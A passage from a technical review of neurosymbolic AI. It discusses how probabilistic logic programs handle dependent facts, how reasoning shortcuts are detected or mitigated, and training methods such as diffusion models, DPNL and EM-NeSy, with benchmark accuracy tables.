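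The two sides also disagree less than it seems about what a probabilistic language can express. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires point out that DeepProbLog can represent dependent facts by adding more independent ones. For example, a new fact C with probability 0.5 and the rules "A if C" and "B if not C" make either A or B true, but never both, with equal probability. Two independent outputs cannot produce this distribution. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this, but note that benchmarks fix the program and nobody adds such facts. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* therefore treats independence as a modelling choice and applies the negative results only to models that assume it.

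The independence assumption is also wrong when the image does not determine the facts. A camera behind a traffic light may show that one lamp is on but not which one. The correct answer is then an even split between the lamps, however much training data is available.

### Removing or reporting shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the training examples, the loss and the set of functions the network can learn. Each of these can be targeted to reduce shortcuts, for instance by training the same network on a second task with different rules. Van Krieken and colleagues consider labelling some of the intermediate facts the most reliable remedy, although it is costly.

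A little direct information about the digits can be enough to rule out a shortcut. The traffic light and the "exactly one" task use the same digits and differ only in their rule. The traffic light's negative examples serve as labels for 1s, and with them the independent network recognised 99.9% of the digits instead of 45%. In the "exactly one" task, swapping the digits is the only shortcut for a network that reads both images with the same weights, so a few labelled digits should in principle rule it out. Real tasks can have many more shortcuts, and the benchmark suite RSBench includes procedures that check a task for them before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) also states that abductive learning has a lower risk of shortcuts if it uses a suitable measure of distance between combinations of facts.

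When labels are unavailable, a system can at least report its uncertainty. *Moose* (2026) names two methods for this, BEARS and neurosymbolic diffusion models. BEARS trains several networks with independent outputs and encourages them to learn different shortcuts. Averaging a network that outputs (0,1) with one that outputs (1,0) gives the even split. But van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2024 that the number of networks needed to cover all possible mixtures can grow exponentially with the number of facts.

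Diffusion models can also represent dependence between facts. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), the model starts with all facts hidden and reveals them gradually. At each step, the network predicts the hidden facts independently of each other, but takes the revealed ones into account. In the "exactly one" task, where either A or B must be true but not both, it could first reveal A as true or false with probability 0.5 each. It then predicts that B is false if A is true, and true if A is false. Because the outputs within each step are independent, existing methods for computing probabilities still work, but the final result can contain dependence. The steps have to be small, because revealing both facts at once could produce the forbidden combinations.

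Training needs complete combinations of facts, which the data do not contain. The method therefore samples combinations that fit the label and uses a loss with three parts. The first rewards the network for reconstructing hidden facts in these samples, the second for predicting the label from partly hidden facts, and the third for sampling a wide range of combinations. Sampling combinations that fit a label is NP-hard in general, so large programs require approximations. Van Krieken and colleagues report the best accuracy among neurosymbolic predictors, and good calibration, on tasks including visual path planning and rule-based driving.

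Like BEARS, the diffusion model cannot tell which reading is right. Its uncertainty can, however, show a human which facts to label.

### Learning without differentiable rules

Training needs a gradient for the network's weights, but *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* argues that the rules need not be differentiable. The probability of a label is a sum over possible worlds, and the rules only determine which worlds are included. An ordinary program can check whether a world belongs in the sum, and the sum remains a smooth function of the network's outputs.

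*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) computes this sum with a search that decides as many combinations as possible at once. The search fixes one fact at a time and calls a procedure, known as an oracle, to check whether the label already follows, is already impossible or is still undecided. In the earlier five-edge example, edge(a,b) has probability 0.5, edge(b,c) and edge(b,d) each have probability 0.8, the other two edges are certain, and the conclusion is path(a,e).

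| Facts fixed so far | Oracle's answer | Probability settled | Bounds on path(a,e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| edge(a,b) missing | impossible | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| edge(a,b) and edge(b,c) present | follows | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| edge(a,b) and edge(b,d) present, edge(b,c) missing | follows | 0.08 | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| edge(a,b) present, edge(b,c) and edge(b,d) missing | impossible | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The search can stop early and return the bounds, which are always correct. Almost any program can serve as an oracle. The search runs the program on the facts fixed so far and counts the result as undecided if the program needs a fact that is still open. Stronger oracles, such as logic solvers, settle more combinations at once but take longer per answer.

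Valentin and colleagues compared this search with ProbLog on sums of multi-digit numbers, using randomly generated digit probabilities. With seven or more digits, ProbLog exceeded the time limit, while DPNL still found exact answers. DPNL assumes independent outputs, and its running time can grow exponentially if the oracle rarely decides early.

*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) uses the rules to create labels for the intermediate facts. The method follows expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating hidden values and fitting a model to them. Suppose the network again gives A the probability 0.6 and B 0.5, and the label is that exactly one is true. "Only A" has probability 0.3 and "only B" has 0.2. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.6 and 0.4, the probabilities of A and B given the label. The network then trains on these two numbers as if they were ordinary labels,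 so A stays at 0.6 and B moves from 0.5 towards 0.4.

The cross-entropy between B's output and its new label has a derivative of 0.4, the same value that differentiating −log S gave earlier. Seibt and colleagues prove that the two gradients always agree if the inference is exact. Training this way therefore leads to the same overconfidence and shortcuts.

The advantage is computational. Seibt and colleagues added long numbers written as digit images and computed the probabilities by belief propagation, which is exact on this task. The table gives the accuracy of the complete sum and the training time.

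| Training method | Two 4-digit numbers | Two 15-digit numbers | Two 100-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the inference | 92.2%, 2.2 min | 72.8%, 7.9 min | 11.6%, 36.3 min |
| Labels inferred as probabilities | 92.5%, 1.3 min | 74.9%, 2.0 min | 9.2%, 8.5 min |
| Only the most probable combination as label | 33.4%, 1.3 min | 30.4%, 2.4 min | 0%, 13.1 min |

Accuracy on long numbers can be low even when the network reads individual digits well. A network that reads 99% of the images correctly gets 92%, 74% and 13% of the sums right, close to the values in the first two rows. Inferring labels reduced peak memory at 100 digits from 90.6 to 35.5 gigabytes, because the system no longer has to store every inference step for backpropagation.

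The last row shows the risk of committing to one combination too early. Abductive learning carries a similar risk, because it trains on the single combination that fits the label and is closest to the network's prediction. Suppose the network gives A 0.6 and B 0.7, so it predicts that both are true, but the label allows only one. Changing either fact would fix the conflict, and which one changes depends on the distance measure. Training on one combination avoids summing over all of them, but Marconato and colleagues note that abductive learning gets stuck in poor solutions more easily than probabilistic methods do.

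Approximate inference can also fail outright. Seibt and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a grid of handwritten digits is a valid Sudoku. With belief propagation, the networks reached 89.7% accuracy on 4 × 4 grids but learned nothing on 9 × 9 grids, whose factor graph has many loops. Their accuracy on the larger grids was presumably 50%, the same as random guessing, although the results table lists it as 0.50%. Using instead a sampling method that weights each sampled grid by the share of Sudoku constraints it satisfies gave 53.3%, hardly better than chance.

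I-MLE and the similar black-box differentiation method estimate a gradient from extra calls to a discrete solver. They suit problems such as finding the shortest path across a map, where a standard algorithm is fast but summing over all possible terrain costs is not. Seibt and colleagues compared I-MLE with their sampling method on maps from the game Warcraft. The network has to infer the cost of each cell from the image, and the label is the shortest path. On 12 × 12 maps, sampling reached 98.8% in 7 minutes and I-MLE reached 95.3% in 27 minutes. On 30 × 30 maps, I-MLE reached 93.4% but took almost four hours, while sampling took 8 minutes but averaged only 69.6%, with large differences between runs.
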